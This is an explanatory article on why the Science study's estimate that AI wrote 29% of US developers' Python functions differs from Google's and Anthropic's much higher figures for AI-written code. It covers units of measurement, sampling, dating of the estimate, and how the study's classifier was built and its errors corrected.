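# The Science study's 29% and company figures for AI-written code: what each measures and why they differ

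## The figures and the apparent contradiction

Programmers have used AI systems to write part of their code since about 2021, and researchers and software companies have published very different estimates of how large that part is. In a paper published in *Science* in January 2026, *Who is using AI to code?*, Simone Daniotti, Johannes Wachs, Xiangnan Feng and Frank Neffke estimated that AI writes 29% of US developers' functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) in Python, a widely used programming language. In April, Google said in its announcement *Cloud Next '26* that AI wrote 75% of the company's new code. In June, the AI company Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that, as of May 2026, its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it was adding to its shared code base.

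The gap is recent. In June 2025, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) put the US figure at 30.1% in *Who is using AI to code?*, an earlier version of the *Science* paper, and called it "remarkably similar" to the rates claimed at Microsoft and Google. Google's figure then rose well above theirs. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives it as 25% in 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Fraga (2026) reported in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* that by October 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was saying the percentage had lost its relevance at the company, which now tracks productivity and quality.

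### How programmers store and share code

A sizable program contains many functions. One function in a shop's website might take a price and a tax rate and return the total. The rest of the program can then use that function by name to calculate a total. Some code, such as settings or the few lines that start the program, sits outside functions.

Programmers keep a project's files in a repository. In its glossary, GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code, compares a repository to a project's folder. Unlike an ordinary folder, a repository also stores the history of every file as a series of commits. A commit is a saved set of changes, recorded with its author and date and usually a short message describing the change. Commits can be any size. One may add three functions, another may correct a single character in an old function, and a third may not change any functions.

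Programmers on a team rarely change the main version of the code directly. They work on a branch, a parallel version of the repository, and then open a pull request, which is a proposal to add their changes to the main version. Colleagues usually review the proposal, commenting on particular lines and asking for further changes if needed. If they approve it, someone merges the changes into the main version. Plenty of code is never merged, because programmers also write scripts to look at a data set once, or try an approach and throw it away.

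Anyone can read a public repository, but only the owner and chosen collaborators can read a private one. Open-source projects, whose software anyone may freely use, modify and share, generally keep their code in public repositories, which also hold other work such as homework. Outside researchers can count only the code they can see, so the *Science* study used public code on GitHub. Google and Anthropic count code in their own repositories, most of which outsiders cannot inspect.

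A commit's author field normally names the person whose account saved the change, so it doesn't show whether that person or an AI tool wrote the code. If someone accepts forty lines from an AI tool and commits them, the commit looks the same as if they had typed every line. How much other evidence there is depends on the kind of tool they used.

### Autocomplete, chat and coding agents

The first widely used AI coding tools were autocomplete tools. GitHub's Copilot, which appeared in 2021, runs inside the programmer's editor and predicts the rest of the line or the next several lines. The programmer accepts the suggestion with a keystroke or keeps typing. An accepted suggestion is ordinary text in a file. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, consider it essentially impossible to tell from a repository whether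 anyone used such a tool to write its code.

The tool's operator is better placed because it can keep tool logs, which record what the tool suggested and what the programmer kept. Meta did this with CodeCompose, its internal autocomplete tool. Meta's programmers accepted 22% of the suggestions, and the tool generated 8% of the company's code. The 22% is a share of suggestions, not of code, so it could rise without AI writing more of the code if the tool made fewer bad suggestions.

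Chat came next, with the public launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. A programmer describes the job in a chat window, reads the answer, copies some or all of it into the editor and often reworks it there. This leaves less evidence than autocomplete does. The editor may record a paste but not where the text came from, and the chat company has the conversation but doesn't know what happened to the answer. The repository contains a sign of the chat only if the programmer mentions it. One group of researchers who looked for explicit mentions of ChatGPT in GitHub commits, pull requests and discussions worked with 467 instances, while the *Science* study covered tens of millions of commits.

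Coding agents spread in 2025. These are AI systems that edit files and run code themselves, rather than only suggesting text to a programmer. Robbes and colleagues describe a coding agent as a language model running in a loop. Given a task, the model outputs a request to use a tool, for instance to read a file, change it or run the project's tests. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is complete. Some agents then commit the changes themselves, or even open the pull request.

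Because an agent takes part in these later steps, it often leaves agent traces, visible marks in the code's public record. The best known is a line in the commit message that begins "Co-authored-by" and names the agent. GitHub created this line to let several people share credit for a commit, and researchers now search for it. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), for example, describes a search of commit records for "claude", "cursor" and "copilot". Other traces include instruction files that agents read before starting work, and branch names with a prefix that identifies the agent. In October 2025, Robbes and colleagues searched GitHub for the email address that Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, puts in its co-author line and found about 2.7 million commits.

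Agent traces are still weak evidence of who wrote a particular line. Users can switch many of them off. Anthropic's *Claude Code settings*, for example, lists the co-author line as an option that is on by default. A trace can also appear where no agent was used. In the spring of 2026 Microsoft changed its editor, VS Code, so that it credited Copilot as co-author by default. According to heise's *WTF*, a report on the change, even an accepted autocomplete suggestion could trigger the credit, and several users complained that it appeared on commits for which they had not used Copilot. It's FOSS, a Linux news site, reported that Microsoft soon turned the setting off again and corrected the false credits. Even an accurate co-author line applies to the whole commit, so it is the same whether the agent wrote ten lines out of five hundred or all of them.

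The data behind the 29% figure end in December 2024, two months before Anthropic released the first preview of Claude Code. Most of the AI-written code in those data must have come from autocomplete and chat, so traces left by coding agents would have been of little use to Daniotti and colleagues. They also had no access to tool logs covering public GitHub. Instead, they trained a classifier to judge from the code alone whether AI wrote it.

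### What an AI share measures

All three headline figures are AI shares. The AI share is the part of a stated body of code that a stated method counts as written by AI, and as a fraction it is

AI share = units of code counted as AI-written ÷ all units of code in the body.

The percentage of code reported as AI-written depends on five choices: what counts as AI-written, the unit (characters, lines, functions or commits), the body of code, the date, and the method of attribution (how each piece of code is classified as written by AI or by a person).

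An invented example illustrates how much these choices matter. Suppose a team merges four functions in a week. A programmer wrote three, with 10, 10 and 20 lines, and an AI tool wrote the fourth, with 60 lines. The team saved the work in two commits, one of which contains the AI's function and one of the short ones. The AI's lines average 40 characters and the programmer's 30. The table gives the AI share under several ways of counting. The last four rows count lines, and each changes one further detail of the example.

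| What varies | How the team counts | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Functions | 1 of 4 = 25% |
| Unit | Commits containing any AI-written code | 1 of 2 = 50% |
| Unit | Lines | 60 of 100 = 60% |
| Unit | Characters | 2,400 of 3,600 = 67% |
| What counts | Leaving out 20 AI lines that the programmer rewrote before merging | 40 of 100 = 40% |
| Body of code | Adding a 100-line AI-written script that the team ran once and deleted | 160 of 200 = 80% |
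| Method of attribution | Using tool logs that missed 15 AI lines pasted from a chat window | 45 of 100 = 45% |
| Date | Counting the month before, when the team had no AI tool | 0% |

The counts in this example are all correct, except in the row where the logs have a gap. The team could publish either 25% or 80% and defend it. The range would be narrower if the AI had written functions of the same length as the programmer's. Determining how closely real code resembles the example would require data.

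Published figures vary in the same ways. Anthropic's leaders have estimated that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, while *When AI builds itself* gives "more than 80%". One difference is that the higher estimate includes scripts and experimental code. Figures can also be similar even though they measure different units. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) examined 128,018 GitHub projects and estimated that between 22.20% and 28.66% of them had adopted coding agents. The upper end is within half a percentage point of the *Science* figure, but it is a share of projects, and a project can count as an adopter if an agent helped with a single commit. AI's share of the code in these projects could therefore be very small or large.

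All three headline figures describe new code. A company's code base also includes years of work from before these tools existed, so the AI share of the whole code base could be far below the AI share of the code added last month.

### Why one side seems to be wrong

Google's 75% and Anthropic's "more than 80%" do not conflict with each other, since two companies can easily differ by that much. The trouble is between the study and the companies. Someone who reads that AI writes 29% of code, and a few months later that it writes 75% or 80%, may well conclude that the researchers have missed most of the AI-written code or that the companies have inflated their numbers. That conclusion comes from setting the figures against four premises:

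1. The figures describe the same date.
2. They describe the same body of code.
3. They use the same definition of an AI share, including the unit and what counts as AI-written.
4. Both counts are accurate.

If the first three premises are true, the figures measure the same quantity, which cannot be both 29% and 75%. The four premises therefore cannot all be true. A reader who decides that one figure must be wrong accepts the first three and rejects the fourth, but rejecting any of the others would also remove the contradiction.

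The first premise is easy to accept because the three publications appeared within about five months of one another. The *Science* abstract also introduces its estimate with "currently", although the data were a year old by then.

People hold the second premise in a loose form. They know that Google's private repositories and the public projects on GitHub contain different code, but they treat each figure as a sample of code in general and expect any large sample to give a similar answer. The wording around the figures encourages this. The title of the study's press release, Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, doesn't mention Python, GitHub or the United States. Economists' habits encourage it too. When Daniotti and colleagues estimated in their 2025 version what AI-assisted coding was worth to the US economy, they had to assume that AI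 use inside companies resembled AI use in open-source projects, and they listed this among the calculation's assumptions.

The third premise is mostly unstated. The *Science* abstract describes AI as "writing" functions, Google's announcement calls code "AI-generated and approved by engineers", and Anthropic describes code "authored by Claude". In everyday English these mean nearly the same thing, so a reader has no obvious reason to ask whether one figure counts functions and another counts lines.

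The fourth premise, accuracy, concerns whether code is correctly attributed to AI or to people once everyone has agreed on what to count. A classifier can mistake a person's tidy code for AI-written code, or miss AI-written code that a programmer has reworked. Tool logs can miss code that came from a chat window. The premise holds if the errors in each figure are small enough, or cancel out well enough, to leave the share close to its true value. The study's figure differs from Google's by 46 percentage points and from Anthropic's by more than 50, so small errors would not close the gap.

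## What the Science study counted

Daniotti and colleagues (2026) collected the Python commits of a large group of GitHub users, extracted the functions that those commits had created or largely rewritten, and used a classifier to estimate how many of the functions AI had written. The 29% describes only those functions, and it depends on how the researchers chose the users, filtered the changes and identified AI-written code.

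### The developers and their commits

The US sample consists of 100,097 GitHub users. For comparison, the researchers randomly selected 2,000 developers from each of China, France, Germany, India and Russia for each year from 2019 to 2024. These 60,000 developers bring the total to the 160,097 given in the abstract. Each point on the other countries' curves is therefore based on a much smaller sample than the US curve, which follows one large population.

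The researchers assigned developers to countries using GitHub profiles, where stating a location is optional. In the June 2025 preprint, an earlier version of the paper, Daniotti and colleagues compared the number of users in each country with numbers derived from IP addresses (the network addresses from which people connect) and found a close match. This supports the country totals, but it doesn't show whether people who state a location use AI as much as people who don't.

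The study assigns each function to the country of the developer who wrote it, so if developers in Ohio and Bangalore contribute to the same project, their functions count towards the US and India. The sample also includes non-professionals. A student's coursework and a salaried engineer's work on a major library both count if they are in public Python projects.

The team copied the repositories of these projects and read their histories with PyDriller, a program that extracts the changes made in each commit. This gave them about 31 million commits from 2019 through 2024. They took 5 million functions from these commits, roughly one for every six, so most commits contributed nothing to the estimate.

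### Functions that are almost entirely new

Most commits adjust existing code, and the study leaves out most of these adjustments. According to the preprint's methods, Daniotti and colleagues kept a function only if the commit had modified more than 80% of its lines. The table applies this rule to invented changes.

| Change made in one commit | Lines modified | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer adds a new 20-line function | 20 of 20 = 100% | Yes |
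| A programmer rewrites most of a 20-line function | 18 of 20 = 90% | Yes |
| A programmer rewrites slightly less of it | 16 of 20 = 80% | No |
| A programmer corrects one line of it | 1 of 20 = 5% | No |
| An autocomplete tool adds five lines to it | 5 of 25 = 20% | No |

Restricting the count to functions that are almost entirely new keeps the commit date close to the date the code was written. The classifier judges each function as a whole, so if someone corrected one line in 2024 in a function from 2019, it would be judging mostly 2019 code, and the study would record the result under 2024. The restriction can still let in old code, because a programmer who pastes an old function into a new file also produces a commit in which every line is new.

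The 80% threshold comes from the preprint. In the *Science* article, Daniotti and colleagues describe the functions as "created or substantially changed", which fits the threshold but gives no number, and they leave the details of the method to a separate supplement. The filter may have changed between versions. The preprint's corpus had about 39 functions per 100 commits, and the published one has about 16.

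Each function that passes the filter counts once, whatever its length, so the 29% is a share of functions, not lines. A developer who wrote 500 functions therefore has fifty times as much influence on the share as one who wrote ten. The preprint's classifier reads at most 512 tokens (words, symbols and fragments of words) of each function, so it sees only part of very long ones.

### The code left out

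The study's most important omission within the projects is probably small edits. Bug fixes, added checks and changes to a few lines make up much of a programmer's work, and the study does not estimate AI's share of them. That share could be lower than 29%, since in 2024 it was easier to ask a chatbot for a complete new function than to have it make a delicate change in a large program. It could also be higher, because autocomplete tools are good at finishing a line or two inside an existing function.

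The study also excludes code outside functions, such as the lines that load other software and short scripts that run from top to bottom without defining a function. These scripts are common in Python data analysis. The study doesn't count configuration files or documentation either. It often counts automated tests, because Python programmers usually write them as functions.

The study leaves out programming languages other than Python. In one of their economic calculations, Daniotti and colleagues use an estimate that Python accounts for about 17% of the code on GitHub. Python was the site's most used language until August 2025, when TypeScript, a language common in web development, overtook it, according to *Octoverse*, GitHub's annual report on activity on its site. AI tools may well be more or less popular among web developers than among the scientists and data analysts who favour Python.

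The study also excludes private repositories, where most of the work takes place. It's FOSS's *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends* cites GitHub figures for 2025, when 63% of projects were public but 81.5% of contributions went to private repositories. Multiplying Python's 17% share by the 18.5% of contributions that were public suggests that public Python code makes up about 3% of activity on GitHub. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since the two percentages measure different things and Python's share may differ between public and private code.

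A small sample of code can still be informative if it resembles the rest, but the researchers used the code that was visible, so they need to argue for that resemblance. Daniotti and colleagues point out that open-source software underlies most commercial software, and that developers use GitHub to collaborate and to show their skills to employers, which ties activity there to professional work. They add that their American estimate is close to the rates reported at leading US firms. The points about open source and careers show that this code matters economically, but not that AI writes the same share of a bank's private Java code, which may be subject to security rules that a volunteer project doesn't have. The comparison with firms is more relevant, but its value depends on what the firms were counting.

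The Science study acknowledges that it covers only open-source Python and that adoption may differ in other languages. It also notes that many programmers in China use a rival site called Gitee, so Chinese developers on GitHub may not be typical. It leaves code quality to future research, and counts a function the same way whether it works well, contains a serious bug or never runs.

### Building examples of human and AI code

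A classifier learns from examples whose correct labels are known. Ordinary commits are not labeled as human-written or AI-written, so the researchers had to assemble one set of functions known to be written by people and another known to be written by AI.

For the human set, the researchers mainly used Python functions from 2018, before capable code-writing models were available. Python style changes over the years, so a classifier trained to tell only these functions from AI code written in 2023 or 2024 might learn to distinguish old code from new code, and then label recent human code as AI-written. To reduce this risk, the researchers added later human-written functions from HumanEval and HumanEval-X, collections of programming problems with solutions used to test code-writing models.

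The preprint's human set had 4,000 functions. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so most of the set is probably the 2018 code, and it does less to prevent recent code from being confused with AI-written code than a reader might expect from the list of sources.

For the AI set, the researchers made a counterpart to each human function. They gave the function to a language model and asked it to describe in English what the code did, what input it needed and what output it produced. They then gave only this description to a second model and asked it to write the code. Suppose the human original was this invented function:

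```python
def tot(p, r):
    return p + p * r
```

The description might be "takes a price and a tax rate and returns the price including tax". From that sentence, a model might produce:

```python
def calculate_total_price(price: float, tax_rate: float) -> float:
    """Return the price including tax."""
    return price * (1 + tax_rate)
```

Both functions in each pair do the same job, so the classifier has to tell them apart by differences in how the code is written, such as the names, the comments and the arrangement of the steps. If the human examples had mostly processed scientific data while the AI examples solved textbook exercises, it could have scored well just by recognising exercises.

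Daniotti and colleagues argue that earlier work, in which one model both described and rewrote the code, made the AI versions too closely correlated with the human originals. Using two models also addresses this problem, because the English description is the only link between the human and AI versions.

In the preprint, Daniotti and colleagues say they generated the AI examples with three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini. Their prompt asked for complete code that carried out the described task, with no commentary. The examples therefore show what one company's models write from a clear description, without human editing. Developers in 2024 also used other companies' models, and they often used AI inside a half-finished file, where the tool could imitate the existing names and style.

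The classifier builds on GraphCodeBERT, a model that other researchers had trained on large amounts of code. GraphCodeBERT converts a function into a long list of numbers that reflect its words and symbols, its comments and how data pass between its variables. An added layer turns those numbers into a probability that AI wrote the function. The researchers calculated the AI share by averaging the results over many functions and correcting the average for the classifier's known error rates.

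### The results

In the United States, the share rose from zero in 2020 to around 5% in 2022 (a figure from the Complexity Science Hub), and then to 29% at the end of 2024. Daniotti and colleagues found that it rose abruptly after the preview release of Copilot, the public launch of ChatGPT and the release of GPT-4 and similar models. That timing is evidence that the classifier detects AI use, because a gradual change in programming style would not be expected to cause abrupt rises after product releases.

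France and Germany came next, at 23% to 24%, followed by India at 20%, Russia at 15% and China at 12%. India started late but caught up quickly. The study suggests that the figures for Russia and China are low because OpenAI and Anthropic block access there and censorship restricts local use, although many people get around these barriers.

The researchers also compared AI use among groups of American developers in 2024. They found no difference between men and women, whom they distinguished by the first names in user profiles. Developers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, and the most experienced used it for 27%.

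"Experience" here means time since a person's first recorded activity on GitHub, so a programmer with twenty years in industry who opened an account in 2024 counts as a newcomer. The measure probably tracks real experience on average, since most professional programmers come across GitHub early, but the gap between actual beginners and experts could be larger or smaller than ten percentage points.

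### From the preprint to the journal

The researchers submitted the paper to *Science* on 19 June 2025. The journal accepted it on 29 December, published it online on 22 January 2026 and printed it on 19 February. Between submission and publication, the corpus shrank considerably, but most of the results changed little. The table's published shares for Germany, France, Russia and China come from the press release by Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna research institute that led the study.

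| | Preprint, June 2025 | Published version, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 80 million | 31 million |
| Functions | 31 million | 5 million |
| Developers | 200,000 | 160,097 |
| AI share, United States | 30.1% | 29% |
| AI share, Germany | 24.3% | 23% |
| AI share, France | 23.2% | 24% |
| AI share, India | 21.6% | 20% |
| AI share, Russia | 15.4% | 15% |
| AI share, China | 11.7% | 12% |
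| Newest US users | 41% | 37% |
| Most experienced US users | 28% | 27% |

The number 31 million appears in both columns but refers to functions in the preprint and commits in the article. Anyone who combines details from the two versions can easily overstate the published study's evidence by a factor of six.

The American share differs by about one percentage point between the two versions, even though the published one uses less than half as many commits and about a sixth as many functions. The estimate evidently doesn't depend on having the larger corpus. The agreement is weaker evidence that the classifier correctly identifies who wrote the code, because both versions use the same general method and would share its faults. Random sampling error is small with millions of functions, but a larger corpus would not reduce bias in the choice of code or in the classifier.

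Some of the smaller comparisons are less stable. Germany is a point ahead of France in the preprint and a point behind it in the press release, so it makes sense to treat them as level. The figure for newcomers fell by four points, and the gap between them and the most experienced users narrowed from 13 points to 10.

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), an economics paper that cites the study, gives a third count of developers, 170,000. So does Corvinus University's *Generative AI gives seasoned developers the edge* (2026), a news item from the Budapest university where Wachs works. The number would fit a sample covering seven years instead of six, which would add 70,000 developers from the other five countries to the 100,000 Americans. The preprint's methods do mention 70,000 such observations. The difference has no visible effect on the main result, since *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*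 gives the American share as 29% to 30%.

### How the end of 2024 became "now"

Daniotti and colleagues dated the estimate to December 2024 in the preprint's abstract but replaced the date with "currently" in the journal's abstract. The description of the study's public data set, *Data from* (2026), uses "today" instead. The body of the *Science* article still dates the estimate to the end of 2024, but many more people read an abstract than a whole paper.

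Complexity Science Hub's press release gives inconsistent dates for the 29%. The opening lines date it to "early 2025", but the summary just below puts the figure at nearly 30% by the end of 2024, and Neffke, quoted further down, refers to the last quarter of 2024.

The wrong date may have come from an ambiguous sentence. In the same release, Wachs describes advances by the Chinese company DeepSeek as "released after our data ends in early 2025". This could mean that the data ended in early 2025 or that DeepSeek released its models then. The second reading fits the facts, because the data stop in December 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 model came out in January 2025. IT:U's *AI Writes Nearly One-Third of New Software Code*, a news item from the Austrian university where Neffke is a professor, followed the first reading and said the data set closed in early 2025. *AI is already writing nearly a third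 of all new software code*, in the trade magazine Inavate, repeated the press release's "early 2025" as the date for the 29%.

Other accounts left the date out of their opening line. Corvinus University opened by saying that AI "now" helps to write nearly 30% of American Python functions, and gave the correct date several paragraphs later. Masiero also used "now" in *AI in software dev*, on the German technology site heise, but later said that the analysis covered 2019 to the end of 2024.

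Some articles date the estimate correctly throughout. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* and ITPro's *AI coding is taking off in the US* both date it to the end of 2024. The ITPro article adds that the Russian and Chinese figures had probably changed in the year since.

Being a year off matters because the share was rising so fast, from around 5% in 2022 to 29% in the last quarter of 2024, or roughly ten percentage points a year. At the same pace, it would have reached about 40% by the time *Science* published the article, so reading "currently" literally could understate the share by about ten points. The study's data can't confirm or refute that estimate, and coding agents may have made the real increase faster.

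Retellings of the study also changed the figure and the code it covers. Complexity Science Hub rounded 29% up to "around one-third" in the text of its release, and Utrecht University used the same phrase. The rounding adds about four percentage points, more than the US figure changed between the preprint and the article. Masiero applied the result to Python code in the US software industry, although the study covers open-source projects and people of any occupation. Inavate extended it in a headline to "all new software code", which includes every language, every country and all private work.

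### "Written by AI" or "written with AI's help"

The accounts also differ on what AI did. IT:U reports in its headline that AI "writes" nearly a third of new code, but in the text that AI "assisted" with nearly a third of new functions. ITPro uses a phrase that covers both, "written or relying on AI". The variation comes from the researchers' own wording. Daniotti and colleagues state in the abstract that AI "writes" 29% of functions, but they introduce their classifier as a way to identify code "written with substantial AI assistance".

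The training data supports describing the 29% as "written by AI", because every AI example was a complete function that a model had generated, with no human editing. The correction for errors also treats each function as either written by AI or not. A function is counted only if nearly all of it is new, so a few AI-written lines in an old function won't add it to the 29%.

Real code is harder to label as human-written or AI-written than the training examples. Three developers in 2024 might use AI in different ways. Ana asks ChatGPT for a function and pastes the answer into the project unchanged. Ben writes the first few lines of a function, lets Copilot finish it, then renames the variables and rewrites one step. Chloe can't work out why a function fails, gets a plain-English explanation from a chatbot, and writes a new version by hand.

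Ana's function is the kind the classifier was trained to recognise, and "written by AI" describes it well. Chloe's should count as human because she wrote all the code, even though AI may have saved her an afternoon. Ben's could be classified as either, because the study has no category for mixed authorship. The result depends on whether his finished function looks more like the AI examples or the human ones.

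Functions like Ben's make the total harder to interpret. Suppose the classifier labels half of all mixed functions as AI-written and makes no other errors. In a group of 100 functions, the share would be 29% if AI wrote 29 alone and people wrote the rest. It would also be 29% if 58 were mixed and people wrote the other 42 alone. AI had a part in twice as many functions in the second group, but wrote none of them by itself. The real mixture is probably somewhere between the two, but we can't tell where from the share alone.

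"Written with substantial AI help" is therefore the safer description, since it covers both Ana's function and Ben's and doesn't imply that nobody edited the code. But this description fits the 29% figure only if "help" means supplying code. If help includes explaining an error, suggesting a design or reviewing a draft, Chloe had help too, and the share of functions written with AI help at the end of 2024 was higher than 29%. Nobody could measure how much higher by analyzing the finished code.

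## How well code reveals its author

Any classifier that judges authorship from code alone will misclassify some functions. Daniotti and colleagues measured their classifier's error rates on examples with known authors and used them to correct the estimated AI share on GitHub. The 29% therefore depends on how closely those error rates match the classifier's error rates on GitHub code.

### From a function to a probability

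GraphCodeBERT splits a function into tokens and gives each one a list of several hundred numbers. Twelve layers of arithmetic then adjust each list using the others. In the invented function `calculate_total_price`, for instance, the numbers for `price` in the last line come to reflect that `price` is one of the function's inputs. The model can do this because its developers trained it to fill in hidden words in code and to predict which variables get their values from which others.

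At the end, one list of numbers represents the whole function. The layer that Daniotti and colleagues added multiplies these numbers by weights and sums the results to give two scores, one for "AI" and one for "human". A formula called softmax converts the scores into a probability. If the scores were 2.0 for AI and 0.5 for human, the probability of AI would be e^2.0 ÷ (e^2.0 + e^0.5), or about 82%.

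During training, the software calculates a penalty by comparing each probability with the known label. An 82% probability that AI wrote a function gets a penalty of 0.20 if AI did write it and 1.70 if a person did. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the average penalty. The researchers ran through their training examples ten times and let the software adjust all of GraphCodeBERT's roughly 125 million weights, as well as those in the added layer.

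Nobody writes rules for what AI code looks like, so finding out which features matter takes a separate analysis. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of detectors, found that the way programmers and models name variables plays a central part. Length can also help. In a mostly Python data set that *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Ispas and Nisioi, 2026) used to train detectors, the median AI-written snippet had 726 characters and the median human one 319. These are only tendencies, since many people also write long functions with descriptive names.

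### What an ROC AUC of 0.96 means

The study's main measure of accuracy is an ROC AUC of 0.96, which describes how well the classifier ranks functions. If you pick one AI-written and one human-written function at random from the test examples, there is a 96% chance that the classifier rates the AI-written one as more likely to be AI-written. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

To label functions, the classifier needs a threshold, such as 50%, above which a function counts as AI-written. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but misses more AI-written code. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the AUC is the area under that curve. You can't work out either rate at a particular threshold from the AUC alone, and an AUC of 0.96 doesn't mean that the classifier labels 96% of functions correctly.

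In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two detectors with average AUCs of 0.82 and 0.80. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of human-written files, the detector with the higher AUC caught 27% of the files containing AI code, while the other caught 36%.

The AUC also doesn't show how reliable a single label is. Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 8%. If AI wrote 29% of the functions, about 82% of those the classifier flags are AI-written. If AI wrote only 5%, as the study estimates for 2022, the figure drops to 37% because there are more human-written functions to flag by mistake. This is acceptable for the study's purpose, which is to estimate the total accurately rather than to label each function correctly.

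The 0.96 may be slightly too high even for the test examples. Daniotti and colleagues set aside 20% of their examples for evaluation and kept the version of the model that did best on them, which tends to slightly inflate its score on those same examples.

In the *Science* article, Daniotti and colleagues also report an "Average Rate of True positives" of 0.95. This may be what the preprint calls average precision and puts at 0.97, rather than the true positive rate its name suggests. Average precision summarises, across all thresholds, what share of the flagged functions are AI-written. The correction needs a true positive rate and a false positive rate, and neither the 0.96 nor average precision provides them.

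### Correcting the total

Let y be the real AI share and d the detected share, the fraction of functions that the classifier labels as AI-written. TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The detected share includes the AI-written functions that the classifier catches and the human ones that it flags by mistake:

d = y × TPR + (1 − y) × FPR

Rearranging this gives the correction in the preprint:

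y = (d − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

In an illustrative sample of 1,000 functions, AI wrote 290 and people wrote 710. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 8%, the classifier flags 261 of the AI-written functions and about 57 of the human-written ones, so the detected share is 31.8%. The formula then recovers the true share, (31.8 − 8) ÷ (90 − 8) = 29%.

The researchers observe only the detected share and take the two rates from their test examples. If the rates differ on GitHub, the same detected share of 31.8% corresponds to a different AI share.

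| Real TPR | Real FPR | AI share if the detected share is 31.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8% | 29% |
| 80% | 8% | 33% |
| 70% | 8% | 38% |
| 90% | 12% | 25% |
| 80% | 12% | 29% |
| 70% | 12% | 34% |

A small error in the FPR changes the AI share more than an equal error in the TPR, because the FPR applies to the 71% of functions that people wrote. Near the values in the first row, each point added to the FPR lowers the share by almost 0.9 points, while each point taken off the TPR raises it by about 0.35. The two errors can also cancel out, as they do in the row with 80% and 12%.

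The preprint applies the formula to average probabilities as well as describing it in terms of labels. The algebra is the same either way.

Error rates will probably differ on real code. A model that wasn't used to make the training examples may write in a different style, and a programmer may edit AI-written code by hand. Renaming the variables, for example, removes some of the most useful clues. Unfamiliar styles and hand edits both make AI-written code harder to catch, which lowers the true positive rate and makes the study's estimate too low.

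Other changes raise the FPR and make the estimate too high. If someone writes a function and asks a chatbot to tidy it, the result may look AI-written. People who read AI code all day may also pick up its habits, such as adding a comment to every step.

### The study's own checks

The best check on the FPR is code written before AI tools were widely available. If AI wrote none of it, y is zero and the detected share should equal the FPR. The study's corrected share for 2020 is about zero, so the classifier must have flagged real GitHub code at close to the rate measured on the test examples. This is reassuring because the 2020 code came from the same broad mix of projects as the later code.

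The check can't rule out a rise in the false positive rate after 2020. But the estimate for 2022 was around 5%, so false positives added no more than about five points that year, even if AI wrote none of the code. There is no similar limit for 2024, after people had two more years to pick up AI habits.

The preprint also includes a placebo test on data from before 2022, in which Daniotti and colleagues found no statistically significant link between programmers' false positives and how much code they produced. This matters for their claims about productivity, but the test doesn't measure how many false positives there were.

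For the published version, the researchers also tested the classifier on code from newer models. The study's data archive contains results for Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and o3, as well as for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 code from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The preprint's training data already included code from both WildChat models, so that test mainly shows whether the classifier works on code written for real users' requests.

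Daniotti and colleagues report that the classifier still worked in these tests, with "somewhat lower accuracy", and that retraining it on code from the newer models helped. They don't quantify the drop in the main text. In the illustrative example, a fall in the TPR from 90% to 80% would raise the AI share from 29% to 33%. The WildChat test also uses code as it appeared in the chat, before anyone pasted it into a project and edited it.

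### Tests of other detectors

Independent researchers have tested similar detectors on a wider range of code. Many report an F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most of the code that belongs under a label and rarely applies that label to other code. The scores below are out of 100 and averaged across the labels.

A detector can do worse on code from models it wasn't trained on, but it doesn't always. Xu and colleagues, who built their examples much as the *Science* study did, trained detectors on code from four 2026 models and tested them on code from four others. With its threshold set to flag 1% of human files, CodeBERT, the predecessor of GraphCodeBERT, scored 72 on the familiar models and 65 on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers' own detector scored 89 on both.

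OpenAI's models may be unusually easy to detect. In one *AICD Bench* test, Orel and colleagues used a detector to classify code as human-written or as the work of a particular family of models. It misclassified only 0.6% of the OpenAI samples as human, compared with 14.5% for DeepSeek, 19.3% for Meta's Llama and 47.6% for StarCoder, a family trained largely on open-source code. The OpenAI samples came from just two models, which probably made them easier to recognize.

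The preprint's training examples came only from OpenAI models, so its TPR may be too high for code written by other companies' models. The effect on the US figure is probably modest. If a third of the AI-written functions came from those models, and the classifier caught 70% of them instead of 90%, the illustrative AI share would rise from 29% to about 32%. The error could be larger for China, where programmers have more reason to use local models.

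**Unfamiliar kinds of code.** In *Droid*, Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on more than a million samples from 43 models. One was GPTSniffer, the CodeBERT-based detector on which the *Science* study modelled its approach. It scored 38 on Python as released and 95 after retraining on the new collection. The low first score may reflect GPTSniffer's original training set, which had only about 7,400 examples, with all of the AI code coming from one model. Daniotti and colleagues also describe GPTSniffer as a detector for JavaScript, whereas their own classifier was trained on Python and applied to Python.

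A change in the code's purpose can affect detection as much as a change of language. A detector that Orel, Paul and colleagues trained only on general-purpose software scored 99 on other general-purpose software, 76 on research and data-science code, and 54 on solutions to programming puzzles. In *AICD Bench*, detectors trained on puzzle solutions averaged 63 on other puzzle solutions and 20 on other kinds of code in the same languages. Some human-written samples were misclassified by every detector, but no AI-written sample was, so unfamiliar code seems especially likely to cause false positives.

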